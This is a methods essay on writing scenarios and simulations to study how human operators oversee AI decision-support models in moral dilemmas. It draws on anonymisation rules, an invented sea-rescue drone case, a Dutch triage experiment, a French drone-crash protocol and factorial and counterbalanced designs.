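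Leaked material isn't necessarily safe to use either, because under the order, classified information doesn't automatically lose its status when someone discloses it without permission. If an agency's contractor or grant holder writes something that he or she believes needs classifying, the writer must protect the text and send it to the agency concerned, which has 30 days to decide. Given the rule on collections, it makes sense to submit the complete scenario with its maps and tables, since a reviewer could miss the problem in a list of separate facts.

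Personal data raise a similar difficulty. The principles of data protection do not apply to anonymous information, according to Recital 26 in the explanatory introduction to the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which PANELFIT's *Definition of Anonymous* quotes. But information is anonymous only if neither the researcher nor anyone else can identify the person by means "reasonably likely to be used".

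Replacing a patient's name with a code does not meet that standard by itself. According to DSGVO-Portal's *GDPR Recital 26*, such pseudonymised data still count as information on an identifiable person if someone could use additional information to link the data to that person. The researcher's list of original facts and their replacements is this kind of additional information. Destroying the list protects the patient but prevents anyone from checking the replacements later.

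Ordinary details can also identify people when combined. The European Data Protection Board's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026, consultation version) give the example of a street on live camera where many people are wearing black suits and many are walking dogs, but only one person is doing both. Similarly, a patient could stand out as the only person in intensive care that week who was a firefighter with newborn twins.

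Whether data are anonymous also depends on who has them. The EDPB describes a hospital that sends excerpts from patient records to an independent research institute. The hospital may know who the patients are, but whether the data are anonymous for the institute depends on whether the institute itself could identify them. This could help a researcher who keeps the material in a laboratory, but it helps much less with a published scenario, which anyone can read. The EDPB cites a court case about a press release in which the judges had to consider what investigative journalists could find out. It also lists friends, colleagues and neighbours among the people who might identify someone, and a neighbour may well know that the firefighter was in hospital.

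The chance of identification must be insignificant in practice, but it does not have to be zero. The EDPB proposes three criteria: No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. Data that meet all three can safely count as anonymous; otherwise they need further analysis. The EDPB also recommends repeating the assessment from time to time. Identification tends to get easier as technology improves and more information becomes available, so a scenario that was safe to publish ten years ago may not be safe to reuse.

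Inventing a patient from scratch avoids most of this, because the details don't relate to any real person. An altered version of one real record still has to pass the test, however much the writer has changed.

Readers may also recognise a historical event behind invented names. Reed and colleagues named their countries after colours, but a story about an archipelago and the sinking of a warship may still remind British or Argentine readers of the Falklands War. They could then judge the real governments, or rely on what they know happened next. To prevent this, the writer has to change the features that make the event recognisable as well as the names, perhaps by moving the conflict from the sea to a mountain border or by giving the weaker country the choice that the stronger one faced. It also helps to ask participants at the end whether the story reminded them of anything, since the writer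 may not be well placed to judge whether the event is still recognisable.

### Where to find invented detail

Public history is the easiest source of scenarios because the facts are open to anyone, historians have often already examined the choice, and readers can compare the scenario with the event. This openness also makes it the source participants are most likely to recognise.

Commanders' own experiences are less familiar to the public and show which dilemmas actually come up. In one study, 151 military personnel each responded to one of two ethical scenarios drawn from commanders' deployments. Their reasoning depended partly on which option they chose, and it also differed between the scenarios. A researcher who used only one scenario might have mistaken its peculiarities for general features of military decisions.

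The researchers in that study deliberately asked few demographic questions, none very specific, so that participants could answer more anonymously on a sensitive subject. This was sensible, since rank, trade and number of deployments might together identify an officer in a small army, but it limits what anyone can learn about how those characteristics affect decisions. The commanders who supply the stories need similar protection, because former colleagues may recognise an incident that the public has never heard of.

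A writer who needs a whole region can use the US Army's Decisive Action Training Environment (DATE). *DATE World* (U.S. Army, 2021) describes it as the Army's official training environment, with conditions and adversaries informed by the intelligence community. It has 24 invented countries across Eurasia, the Indo-Pacific, Africa and the polar regions, according to *The Army's Training Environment* (Dunn, 2025). The countries occupy real terrain, so trainers can use existing maps, but they have different borders and new names. All of DATE is unclassified and publicly releasable.

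DATE began in 2011 with five countries in one region. Dunn, who worked on it at the Army's Training and Doctrine Command, stresses that it was meant as a background for scenarios, not a scenario itself. It describes each country's politics, armed forces, economy, society and infrastructure, and trainers can change these or move the borders again. The Australian Army's *Decisive Action Training Environment* site offers the same world to the Australian Defence Force, the rest of the government and partner nations. In 2023, a DATE-based exercise in Australia involved more than 30,000 people.

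This wide use has clear advantages for a study with military operators. Many participants will already know the countries, which saves a long briefing, and separate research teams could set their dilemmas in the same place. But someone who has spent years training against one of these countries, Olvana, may see it as the enemy before reading the facts of the dilemma. Olvana has military attributes, capabilities and tactics similar to those of China's army, according to the U.S. Army's *Jungle and Arctic training highlighted at AUSA Global Force Symposium*, although an official in the Army's *Decisive Action Training Environment* insisted that DATE was "not a rehash of yesterday's headlines about any place in the world." The resemblance to China's army is useful for preparing troops, but in an ethical test it could bring back the loyalties that the fictional names were supposed to remove.

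Wholly generated cases, such as the patients in the Dutch triage experiment, carry the lowest risk of exposing anyone's information, and a researcher can produce as many as the design needs. But they are more likely to be implausible. Age, illnesses and medication are related in real patients, so a program that picks each one separately will produce unrealistic combinations. Matching generated cases to documented ones, as researchers have done with business scenarios for language models, may help.

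These sources can also be combined. A writer could take the moral conflict from a commander's account, set it in a fictional country with no obvious real counterpart, and generate the remaining details. This would keep the hardest part to invent, a choice that a real person found difficult.

### Settling the facts in advance

A writer who invents a scenario's facts can also make them indisputable. Kohno, Acar and Loh (2023) did this with a set of dilemmas for computer-security researchers in *Ethical Frameworks and Computer Security Trolley Problems*. They began with dozens of scenarios like those they had met in their work, but found many unsuitable. Some only covered what to do after a researcher had done something questionable. Others were too open-ended, had a fairly uncontroversial answer, or depended on harms and benefits that would take extensive research to estimate.

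Kohno and colleagues wanted their main scenarios to present a choice between two options that was still to be made, and on which consequentialist and deontological theories would give clear and opposite answers.

In one scenario, a wireless medical implant has a security flaw. The manufacturer has gone out of business, so nobody can repair the software, but patients still use the device and new patients still receive it. The researchers who found the flaw must tell either everyone or no one. If they disclose it, frightened patients may refuse or remove a device that would have given them ten more years of life, but if they keep quiet, patients can't make an informed choice about the device.

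Kohno and colleagues then stipulate that there is no chance of anyone exploiting the flaw, and that the field would learn nothing new from hearing about it. Without these stipulations, two people with the same values might disagree just because one expects an attack and the other doesn't. With the risk fixed at zero, they have to argue about whether patients' health matters more than their right to know.

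In the border scenario from the REV study, a sentence ruling out nuclear escalation would have made it easier to interpret a participant's choice of the ground assault. But such a sentence only helps if participants believe it. A security specialist, for example, may find it very hard to accept that a known flaw carries no risk, and may answer as if it carried some. Researchers can check for this by asking participants afterwards what they assumed.

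Kohno and colleagues tried out drafts in university seminars and courses, asked other security researchers for comments and revised whatever was ambiguous. This resembles the check with practitioners, but they wanted to know whether the dilemmas worked as dilemmas, not whether people would decide as they would have in the original cases. They say that the scenarios are not realistic and that the real world is full of uncertainty.

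Scenarios that stipulate every fact can't show how operators handle doubt, which is a serious objection to using them to test a decision-support model. Operators rarely know whether a building is empty or whether a patient will recover, and much of their work is deciding what to believe.

A writer can answer part of the objection by stating a probability, such as a 30% chance that civilians are in the building. Participants then all have the same figure, so they can argue about whether the risk is acceptable without also arguing about its size.

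But operators seldom have a stated probability. They usually have a model's estimate, which may be wrong. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB's *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper from a German sensor company and a research institute, includes an invented example. A submarine's surveillance software detects a fishing boat but can't classify it as military or civilian. The screen shows the software's confidence in each classification and warns that it needs the user's help. Coloured overlays on the image then show that a harpoon on the boat had wrongly raised the software's confidence that the boat was military.

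The choice between the two methods depends on the purpose of the test. To find out what risks people think are acceptable, the writer should state the probability as a fact. To find out whether operators notice a model's mistakes, the writer should present the probability only as the model's estimate and include evidence that would let a careful person doubt it. The fishing-boat case includes such evidence, but the overlays point straight to the error, and a harder version would have users find the harpoon themselves.

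### An illustrative case: the sea-rescue drone

This illustrative case is entirely invented, including its "original" record. A coastguard drone is searching at night with one life raft on board. Its camera clearly shows three fishermen in the water. Further away, the software has found a heat signal that could be eight people from a missing dinghy or a group of seals. The drone can reach only one of the two places. A decision-support model recommends dropping the raft where the expected number of lives saved is higher, and the operator makes the final choice.

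| Original record | Scenario | Reason for the change |
|---|---|---|
| A named strait, a named coastguard station and an exact date | An invented strait on a cold spring night | The place and date would lead readers to news reports. Cold and darkness stay because they affect survival. |
| A named drone with 22 minutes of fuel left | A drone that can reach one group before it must turn back | The fuel figure could help someone work out where the drone can't search. The decision needs only the limit. |
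| A 55% chance that the signal is people, with the software's test results in high waves | A 60% chance, stated as a fact | The test results expose a weakness in the system. The stated chance keeps the doubt but prevents arguments about the software. |
| A skipper and his two sons | Four crew members | The family could be identifiable even without names. |
| Eight migrants of a stated nationality | Ten passengers of no stated nationality | The number could point to the event, and the nationality would bring in the politics of migration. |
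| The coastguard's internal order on priorities | An instruction to save as many lives as possible, with the final decision left to the operator | The wording is confidential, but participants need to know the aim and who decides. |
| What the heat signal turned out to be | Nothing | Participants should decide with what the operator knew at the time. |

For simplicity, these figures assume that the raft saves everyone in the group it reaches and that the others die. In the original, sending it to the heat signal saves 0.55 × 8 = 4.4 people on average, while sending it to the fishermen saves three for certain. In the scenario, the figures are 0.60 × 10 = 6 and four. The heat signal offers about one and a half times as many expected survivors in both versions, so the model recommends it both times. The moral difficulty also remains, because the operator would have to leave people who are visible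 on the screen for others who may not be there.

A careless replacement could have lost this. If the writer had changed the chance to 35%, the expected number saved at the heat signal would have been 3.5, and the model would have recommended helping the crew. The story would have read almost the same, but an operator who wanted to help the people on the screen would no longer have had to overrule the model.

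Some of the other changes depend on the research question. Leaving out nationality makes sense in a study of how people choose between certain and uncertain rescues. But if the study asks whether operators treat migrants and local fishermen equally, the decision depends partly on nationality, so the writer would have to keep it in some form and accept that the scenario will be politically sensitive.

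Rescue coordinators might still find a fault in the new version. For instance, they might ask whether the crew are wearing survival suits, which would give them time to wait for a ship. If the original record mentioned the suits and the writer deleted them as mere equipment, the writer has to put them back.

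## Giving the operator a task to perform with the model

In the sea-rescue case, the operator makes one decision, with all the facts provided and nothing else to attend to. A real coastguard operator would also have fuel running down, a radio to answer and perhaps a second boat in trouble an hour later. An interactive simulation can recreate some of these demands.

Workload matters because operators can't use advice they don't notice. A participant who reads a vignette will almost certainly read the recommendation printed below it, but an operator watching ten aircraft may miss it. Time pressure matters because it makes waiting a decision with consequences. A participant can spend five minutes comparing two patients in a written vignette without harming either, but in a simulation both may get worse in that time.

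When resources are scarce, each decision affects later ones. With one bed left, the operator has to decide who needs it most and whether to keep it free in case someone sicker arrives. With a vignette, researchers can ask about such a policy only in the abstract. Seeing the consequences of their decisions lets operators judge how their policy is working and change it. That makes the task more natural, but it also means that operators are more experienced when they make the tenth decision than when they make the first.

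### Sixteen patients and nine beds

Van den Bosch and colleagues ran a pandemic triage experiment in February 2021. Their simulator generated 64 fictitious patients, each with a symptom severity, fitness level, age, gender, marital status and profession. The researchers made sure the combinations were coherent, so no 18-year-old had four children. Each patient had a card with an artificial face and a short life story. The patients came in four series of 16, one for each condition of the experiment.

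The simulated hospital had three intensive-care beds, six ward beds and unlimited home treatment. Every shift brought 16 patients, so at least seven had to be treated at home unless a bed came free. Patients arrived at irregular intervals, more of them had severe symptoms than intensive care could take, and a seriously ill patient could die while waiting for a decision. Participants heard only that a shift usually brought between 12 and 20 patients, so they couldn't know when it was safe to give away the last bed unless they had counted the patients in earlier shifts.

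The researchers told participants to follow a simplified version of the official Dutch guidelines as closely as possible and to do good for as many people as possible. The guidelines include some non-medical considerations. For example, a health worker who caught the virus on duty has a stronger claim to care than a similar patient with another job. Where the guidelines gave no clear answer, participants could decide as they thought best. A health model, which the researchers did not claim was medically valid, then used each patient's symptoms, characteristics and treatment to calculate how the patient fared. It provided feedback during the task and the number of survivors after one simulated day.

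The 21 participants were between 19 and 47 years old, with an average age of 27. All had higher education and were comfortable with technology. The researchers excluded medical students and professionals to keep the group homogeneous.

Participants worked on laptops, three to a room, with a printed copy of the guidelines beside them. They watched a tutorial of about seven minutes and then practised using the screen by selecting a patient, reading a card and sending someone to a ward. The practice did not include any triage, so their first triage decisions counted as data.

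### Four ways to run the ward

In the baseline condition, participants triaged 16 patients alone. They then answered the questions about whether social facts such as age should affect who gets a bed. The researchers asked these after the first shift so that participants would have some idea of what the facts meant in the task. The three assisted conditions followed in random order, each after a short video on how the collaboration worked.

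In the advice condition, the model showed statistics on earlier patients and recommended a treatment, and the participant decided which treatment to give. The researchers warned participants that the data were preliminary and the advice might contain errors.

In the second assisted condition, the participant and the model divided the patients. If the beds had run out and the model had to give a patient less care than it would otherwise have chosen, it alerted the participant, who could take over that patient. It also handed over patients with nearly equal priority, so many of the hard cases went back to the participant. *Agent Allocation of Moral Decisions in Human-Agent Teams* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2025) studies a similar arrangement for firefighting, in which the model allocates the moral decisions between itself and a person.

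In the last condition, the model triaged all 16 patients using instructions given beforehand. The participant could watch but could not change any decision.

When the model made decisions itself, it gave each patient a score:

score = severity + (fitness + age + profession + gender + marital status) / 5

Severity is 1 for mild symptoms, 2 for moderate and 3 for severe. Each of the five facts in brackets adds between −1 and +1. A patient with a score of at least 3 goes to intensive care, one with a score from 2 up to 3 goes to a ward, and anyone below 2 goes home. If no bed of the right kind is free, the patient gets the next level of care down.

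Unless the participant had asked for something else, the values for age and profession came from the guidelines, which favour younger patients and health workers infected on duty. Gender and marital status counted only if the participant wanted them to.

Van den Bosch and colleagues give the example of a participant who would favour older people, women, married people and care workers. A single, 28-year-old male librarian arrives with moderate symptoms and low fitness. The five facts about him add up to −4, so his score is 2 − 0.8 = 1.2, and the model sends him home. A married, 62-year-old nurse has the same symptoms and fitness but a score of 2 + 0.6 = 2.6, and gets a ward bed.

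The same formula gives a different result for a participant who stated no preferences. The librarian would gain 0.5 for his age and lose 0.5 for his fitness, so he would score exactly 2.0 and go to the ward. The nurse would also score 2.0 if she had caught the virus on duty, but otherwise she would score 1.8 and go home. For patients with moderate symptoms, small changes in the instructions could decide whether they got a bed.

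### What the researchers measured and found

The researchers wanted to know whether the operator had meaningful control over the joint decisions, and they divided this into three parts.

After each shift, participants rated four statements that measured how much control they felt. Two were about keeping an overview and feeling time pressure, and two were about whether they had decided appropriately and distributed care well. Participants also looked again at four randomly chosen patients and rated how content they were with what had happened to those patients.

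To measure compliance with the guidelines, the experienced ambulance nurse acted as medical expert and went through all 64 patient cards. For each card, he judged whether intensive care, a ward bed and home treatment would each follow the guidelines, and explained why. This took three hours. Compliance is the proportion of decisions that matched his judgments.

The last measure was how consistent the participant's decisions were with the values they had stated in the questionnaire, on the scale from −1 to +1.

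| Condition | Who decided | Compliance with the guidelines | Average consistency with stated values | Moral load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The participant | Lowest | −0.02 | Higher |
| Advice | The participant, after seeing a recommendation | Second highest | 0.12 | Higher |
| Divided patients | The participant for some patients, the model for others | Highest | −0.22 | Higher |
| Model alone | The model, on prior instructions | Not detectably different from baseline | −0.14 | Lowest |

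Overall, 54% of decisions complied with the guidelines, but nobody could have reached 100%. If the expert thought seven patients in a series needed intensive care, for instance, at least four would have to go without unless beds came free, so the best possible score would be 12 out of 16, or 75%. Publishing the best possible score for each series would have let readers see how far participants fell short.

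The conditions with the best compliance also had the most survivors in the health model. Participants' sense of control did not differ detectably between conditions (the test result corresponds to a p-value of about 0.10), and neither did their contentment with the decisions. The abstract nevertheless reports that participants who received advice or divided the patients "were able to exercise more control". That may fairly describe the compliance scores, but the questionnaire responses about sense of control do not support it.

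Moral load, the effort of weighing moral considerations, was lowest when the model acted alone. But three of the four statements that measured it were about participants' own choices, such as having to make choices they would have been reluctant to make in real life. Participants made no choices in this condition, so they could hardly have agreed with those statements. The fourth statement, about feeling responsible for the patients' well-being, would have been more informative by itself.

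Participants also rated the task's believability on a three-point scale. They found the assisted version in which the model acted alone significantly less believable than either of the other two assisted versions. They also liked it least, and several told the experiment leader that they felt less involved. The difficulty ratings did not differ.

The researchers suggest that people lost interest in this condition because the model gave them few cues about what it was doing. Given these ratings, people may also have lost interest because they didn't believe a hospital would let a computer do this. The story may seem less far-fetched to new participants than it did in February 2021, so a repeat of the experiment could find a different level of involvement for that reason alone.

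### How far the model explains the better decisions

Van den Bosch and colleagues conclude that compliance is best when the human has the final word, either directly or by sharing out the patients. They argue that when the model acted alone, the human could not influence the decisions and compliance suffered.

The baseline is a problem for this explanation, because participants had complete control there and complied least. They were quite likely still learning, since the baseline always came first and nobody had practised triage before it. But if inexperience explains their low compliance, it may also explain much of the improvement in the later conditions, and then the study provides little evidence about whether the model helped. Otherwise, control by itself doesn't produce compliance.

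A more optimistic reading is that the human and the model caught each other's mistakes and did better together than either did alone. This is plausible, particularly for the condition in which the model handed the hard cases back to the human. A second unaided shift at the end would have helped to test it. If participants had complied as often in that shift as they did when they had advice, practice would have been enough to explain the gain.

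Practice can't explain the differences between the assisted conditions in the same way, because their order was random. But each condition had its own series of patients. If the series for the divided condition happened to contain more clear-cut cases, everyone would have scored better there whatever the model did. The researchers made the four series similar but don't report checking that they were equally difficult. To correct for any difference, they would have had to rotate the series across conditions, because randomizing the order still left each condition with the same patients.

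The result for the model acting alone also depends on this particular model. If a participant wanted to favour older patients, the model did so, although the guidelines favour younger ones. The expert would then have marked some of its decisions as violations, so following the participant's wishes lowered the model's compliance. A model programmed to copy the expert's judgments would have done much better without any human involvement, and a worse set of rules would have made human involvement look even more valuable. The experiment therefore compares human involvement with one set of rules, not with autonomy in general.

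Participants also had different beds free when they met the same patient, so different decisions don't show that their values differed. Van den Bosch and colleagues report that many participants "looked ahead" by sending a severely ill but relatively fit patient to a ward to save an intensive-care bed for someone in worse condition. They call this a smart strategy that improved the whole group's compliance, but acknowledge in their limitations that they could not establish from this design whether participants used the strategy or whether it worked.

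To find out whether participants looked ahead, one could record the state of the hospital at every decision and compare only the moments when a severely ill patient arrived and an intensive-care bed was free. Participants who looked ahead should have been less willing to use the last bed than the first. With 21 people and three beds, there would be few such moments to compare, but they would be better evidence than comments after the session.

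### Why stated values seemed to have no effect

The consistency scores were near zero, so the researchers said that the measured values did not influence triage decisions. They mainly blamed the questionnaire, but they also considered that the patient cards might have been too abstract, or that participants had no real opinions about whether marital status should matter.

All of these could have contributed, but none explains the result when the model acted alone. In that condition, the model used the participant's stated values directly in its formula. The scores compared its decisions with those same values, so it didn't matter whether the values were sincere. Nor did it matter whether the cards were emotionally moving, because a formula has no emotions. For anyone who had stated a preference, the values influenced the decisions by design, yet the average consistency was still −0.14.

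The scoring must therefore be at least partly at fault. According to the article, if a participant gives priority to married patients, sending a married patient to intensive care scores +1, a ward bed scores 0 and home treatment scores −1. The score does not depend on how ill the patient is. Patients with mild symptoms should go home whatever their marital status, but a participant who sends a married one home loses a point for violating an irrelevant value. Participants also have few chances to earn a point this way, because intensive care has room for only three patients.

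The published spread of the scores is also puzzling. In the advice condition, the standard deviation is 0.98, almost the largest possible for averages between −1 and +1. Nearly every participant would have had to score close to −1 or +1. That is very hard to do with three intensive-care beds, so the calculation was probably not quite what the article describes.

A better test would use pairs of patients with the same symptoms and fitness who compete for the same bed. If a participant has said that parents should have priority, and chooses the parent in eight pairs out of ten, the stated value seems to have some influence. If the participant chooses the parent only about half the time, it probably doesn't. This test would give the simulation the main advantage of a vignette, a controlled difference between two patients. The simulator would have to ensure that exactly one bed was free whenever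 a pair arrived.

Van den Bosch and colleagues also suggest learning about people's values through dialogue or immersive situations, where participants can show their preferences by what they do. That may give more considered answers, but it would not fix the scoring.

### What professionals reported in the same task

In November 2020, three months before the main experiment, van der Waa and colleagues tried an earlier version of the task on seven health professionals. Four had done triage as volunteers, for example for the Red Cross, and three worked in a hospital. They thought aloud during the task, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Their comments explain reactions that a rating scale only records.

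The professionals liked the advice condition best, though the article's counts range from three of the seven to all of them. Most said they preferred it because they made every decision themselves. Six liked the model acting alone least because they couldn't directly influence its decisions. The seventh favoured it only if a human could overrule it.

Five professionals found it hard to keep an overview when they divided the patients with the model. They felt that they had to watch the model's patients as well as their own, because every intensive-care bed the model filled was one they could no longer use. Dividing the patients was supposed to reduce their workload, but sharing the beds partly cancelled that benefit for them. The other two trusted the model to follow their values and concentrated on their own patients, which reduced their workload but also made them less likely to notice a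 mistake.

The simulation also offered explanations of the model's decisions, such as which facts about a patient had counted most. The professionals said afterwards that the explanations were useful, but they had hardly read them. "If I read one explanation, I miss out on three other patients", one said about the condition in which the model acted alone. In a vignette study, the explanations might well have appeared to work, since participants would have had time to read them.

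Average ratings of responsibility for the patients' well-being fell slightly, from 4.58 out of 5 when the model gave advice to 4.16 when it took some of the patients. In the interviews, the professionals said they did not feel responsible for decisions the model had made. None of them felt that answering a questionnaire about their values gave them control over the model, even when they thought it had followed their answers.

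This result is much clearer than the laypeople's ratings, which showed no detectable difference in felt control. Professionals may care more about losing control of patients, but the main reason may be the questions. The interviewer could ask directly whether someone felt in control, whereas the laypeople rated statements such as whether their decisions had led to a good distribution of care. Van den Bosch and colleagues acknowledge that someone might agree with that statement even if they had no influence over the model. However, the seven people interviewed about human control may have guessed which answer interested the researcher.

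### Choosing where a damaged aircraft falls

Participants in the triage task make one moral decision after another and know from the beginning that this is their task, whereas a French protocol puts a single moral decision in the middle of routine work. *Human-Robot Systems Facing Ethical Conflicts* (Collart, Gateau and colleagues, 2015) describes a trial of this protocol at ONERA, the French aerospace laboratory, and ISAE-SUPAERO, an aerospace engineering school.

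Each of the 22 participants supervised ten simulated unmanned aircraft surveying a city. To keep participants busy, the researchers had them continuously manage flight parameters and memorise instructions to carry out later. Then one aircraft was damaged, and the participant had to choose which of two areas it would crash in. Both areas were inhabited in the moral case and uninhabited in the control case. According to the workshop paper *Human-robot systems facing ethical conflicts* (2015), the protocol derives from the trolley dilemma, in which harm to some people can only be avoided by harming others.

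The aircraft had its own default choice, displayed on the screen, which the participant could accept or change. Collart and colleagues wanted to know whether operators would take account of a machine that seemed to make ethical decisions, and they expected distrust. Only one participant left the decision to the aircraft, but eye tracking showed that 19 of the 22 never saw the default choice, so they can't have rejected it out of distrust. Any of them who made the same choice as the aircraft may have done so by coincidence. The researchers left the question open and blamed a badly designed decision window.

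Without the eye tracker, this result would have looked like evidence about trust in moral machines. Studies in which operators seem to ignore advice should therefore check whether the operators noticed it. The triage professionals are a milder example, because they knew about the explanations but chose not to spend time on them.

Only the prediction that people's answers in a questionnaire would match what they had done was clearly confirmed. Eighteen of the 22 made a choice that the researchers classed as utilitarian, giving reasons such as the number and age of the people on the ground. The researchers expected the moral choice to take longer than the control case. It took 14.1 seconds on average, against 11.9, but the times varied so much between people that the difference could easily be due to chance. Response times also depended on which case came first, perhaps because the first crash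 was a surprise. A sensor on the forehead detected changes in blood oxygen that fitted the predicted increase in activity at the front of the brain, but Collart and colleagues did not count this as confirmation, because surprise or movement could have caused the changes.

For the next version, the researchers planned three kinds of crash, with 40 repetitions of each. The operator would choose between two inhabited areas, two uninhabited areas, or one of each. Brain measurements need many repetitions, but these would remove the surprise that a real operator would feel. Someone who has already crashed dozens of aircraft on a city has probably settled on a rule and may no longer be thinking about the people below. The study could then measure the response to a moral choice more precisely, but it would be less like the emergency it was meant to represent.

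A researcher who wants to know how people react to an unexpected dilemma can probably use only each participant's first crash. That requires a large sample, since 22 people would provide only 22 decisions, half of them in the control case.

### Choices for the designer

To turn the sea-rescue case into a simulation, a designer would have to decide the operator's role. The operator could choose where the raft goes after seeing the model's advice, approve or veto the model's choice, or set priorities before the drone takes off. Each role gives the operator different powers, and the questions asked afterwards have to suit them. It makes little sense to ask people how they felt about their choices if the model made them all. If the operator is given responsibility but can't intervene, the study can show how people feel about that but not how well they oversee the model.

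Training should cover making decisions as well as using the interface. The simplest approach is a full practice shift that does not count toward the results, followed by more practice until performance stops improving. Participants should also show that they can find the model's recommendation on the screen. The practice shifts should include some bad advice, because participants who have seen only good advice may learn that checking it is a waste of time. The errors should vary, because participants who see only one kind will learn to look only for that kind.

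The time limit should come from the real task where possible. In the sea-rescue case, the operator might have until the drone must turn back, which is more natural than an on-screen countdown. If the study is meant to test explanations, operators need enough time to read them, or the results will mainly reflect the lack of time. Running the task at two speeds would be more informative. An explanation that improves decisions at the slower speed but goes unread at the faster one may still be useful in planning, though not in an emergency.

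Feedback is harder to get right because operators can draw the wrong lessons from it. Suppose the operator follows the model's advice, drops the raft at the heat signal, and learns a minute later that the signal came from seals. If there was a 60% chance that the signal was people, this will happen 40% of the time even when the advice is sound. The operator may still trust the model less next time and help whoever is visible on the screen. Operators also learn the simulator's rules from feedback. If they notice that ward patients usually survive, they will start to hold back intensive-care beds, which could cause deaths in a real hospital.

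A simulation without feedback loses much of its advantage over a vignette. A reasonable compromise is to show immediately what the operator has used up, such as the raft, the bed or the fuel, and to reveal what happened to the people only at the end. If the study is about how trust develops over time, the designer will have to show outcomes as they happen, and should prearrange them so that everyone who makes the same choices sees the same ones.

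*Experimental approach & Ethics* (Tessier, 2019), a lecture by one of the researchers behind the aircraft protocol, lists what participants need to know before they start: the purpose of the experiment, the procedure and the risks. Tessier also insists that they can leave at any time without consequences. An ethics committee must approve the experiment before it begins. Tessier adds "(really?)" next to "purpose of the experiment", an understandable doubt because participants who know that a study is about ignoring a machine's advice will look for the advice. If the committee agrees, a designer can describe the task and its risks honestly and leave the exact hypothesis for the debriefing.

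The debriefing is also the best chance to find out how operators made their decisions. Van den Bosch and colleagues came to doubt their rating scales because participants had to remember how a decision had felt. They suggest reconstructing the situation, having participants decide again and interviewing them about it. In the sea-rescue simulation, the researcher could replay the moment of choice and ask what the operator had noticed, what they thought the heat signal was, and whether the model's advice had made any difference. The researcher should ask these questions before revealing the outcome, since people who know that the signal came from seals may wrongly remember having had doubts. The researcher should then tell participants where the advice really came from. The triage professionals believed that it represented the judgment of other doctors, and they should not return to their hospitals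 still believing this.

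## Varying the scenario and the advice across trials

One run of the sea-rescue simulation shows what an operator did with one set of facts and one recommendation, but not why. To find out, a researcher has to run another trial and change the facts of the case, the model's advice, or the order of the trials. If two of these change at once, the researcher can't tell which made the difference. An operator who sends the raft to the heat signal the first time and to the fishing crew the second may have noticed that the chance of finding anyone was lower, followed different advice, or felt bad about having just left four people to drown.

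### Sixteen versions of one rescue

Suppose the researcher varies four facts and gives each of them two possible values:

- The chance that the heat signal is people: 30% or 60%.
- The number of people who would be there: 10 or 20.
- Whether the four crew members visible on the camera are wearing survival suits.
- Whether the people in the missing dinghy are tourists or migrants.

Combining four facts with two values each gives 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 versions, which is called a full factorial design. Each value of a fact appears in eight versions, so comparing operators' decisions between the two sets of eight gives that fact's average effect. The full set also lets researchers detect interactions, where the effect of one fact depends on another. For example, operators might leave the crew to help tourists whether or not the crew have survival suits, but leave them to help migrants only if they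 have suits.

Sixteen nearly identical rescues would tire people and make it obvious what the researcher is changing. One economy is to show only the eight versions in which an even number of facts take their second value:

| Version | Chance of people | Number of people | Crew in survival suits | People in the dinghy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10 | No | Tourists |
| 2 | 60% | 20 | No | Tourists |
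| 3 | 60% | 10 | Yes | Tourists |
| 4 | 60% | 10 | No | Migrants |
| 5 | 30% | 20 | Yes | Tourists |
| 6 | 30% | 20 | No | Migrants |
| 7 | 30% | 10 | Yes | Migrants |
| 8 | 60% | 20 | Yes | Migrants |

Each value still appears four times, so the researcher can estimate the average effect of each fact, assuming that the other three have no joint effect that mimics it. But the half set cannot separate some pairs of interactions. In versions 1, 2, 7 and 8, the chance and the number are either both low or both high. They are also the only versions that combine tourists with a crew without suits, or migrants with a crew in suits. If operators choose the heat signal more often in these four versions, the reason may be that a higher chance matters more to them when there are more people to save, or that they are reluctant to leave an unprotected crew for migrants.

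Arithmetic alone makes the first explanation likely. Raising the chance from 30% to 60% adds three expected survivors in a group of 10 and six in a group of 20. The second explanation would be evidence of something close to prejudice, and is probably the one the researcher wanted to know about.

Having a second group of participants judge the other eight versions solves the problem, because in those versions one interaction is subtracted from the other instead of added to it. Suppose that when the chance and the number are both low or both high, operators choose the heat signal more often than when they differ, by 20 percentage points in the first half and 4 in the second. The two interactions then have a sum of 20 and a difference of 4, so they must be 12 and 8 points. A small loss remains, since the researcher still can't separate a joint effect of all four facts from a chance difference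 between the groups.

### A balanced order for four conditions

Order needs a design of its own. The triage experiment had four conditions, which allow 24 different orders, but four orders are enough to balance them:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Baseline | Advice | Model alone | Divided patients |
| 2 | Advice | Divided patients | Baseline | Model alone |
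| 3 | Divided patients | Model alone | Advice | Baseline |
| 4 | Model alone | Baseline | Divided patients | Advice |

Every condition appears once in each position and comes directly after each of the others once. Practice and tiredness therefore affect all four conditions about equally, which was not possible in the Dutch experiment because the baseline always came first. The groups should be the same size, so a researcher would recruit 20 or 24 people instead of 21. Shuffling the order separately for each participant, as Reed and colleagues' software did, works about as well in a large sample but can leave a small one unbalanced.

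Balancing the order of conditions does not help if one condition changes how people approach the next. Someone who has worked with the model may keep using its way of ranking patients when triaging alone, whereas people who triage alone first learn nothing about the model. Baselines measured after working with the model would then be too good, and the experiment would underestimate how much the model helps. A researcher can check for this by comparing only the first condition each group completed, although this discards three-quarters of the data.

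### A thousand people and two scenarios

The scenarios in a study are a sample, as the participants are, because the writer could have written others. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) argues that anyone who wants to generalise beyond the stimuli used must treat them as random effects, so that the analysis allows for unpredictable differences between stimuli as it does for differences between people. The researcher need not have drawn the stimuli at random, as long as he or she could have chosen other words, pictures or situations.

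Suppose that advice has no average effect across all the scenarios someone might have written, but that its effect varies between scenarios with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, pushing people towards the recommended action in some and away from it in others. A researcher picks some scenarios, gives advice to half the participants, and tests for an average effect at the 5% significance level. The table assumes that choices split about evenly and, for simplicity, that one person's answers to different scenarios are independent.

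| Participants | Typical error with 2 scenarios | Typical error with 20 scenarios | False alarms if the analysis ignores differences between scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10.0 points | 3.2 points | 17% |
| 1,000 | 7.4 points | 2.3 points | 55% |
| 10,000 | 7.1 points | 2.2 points | 85% |

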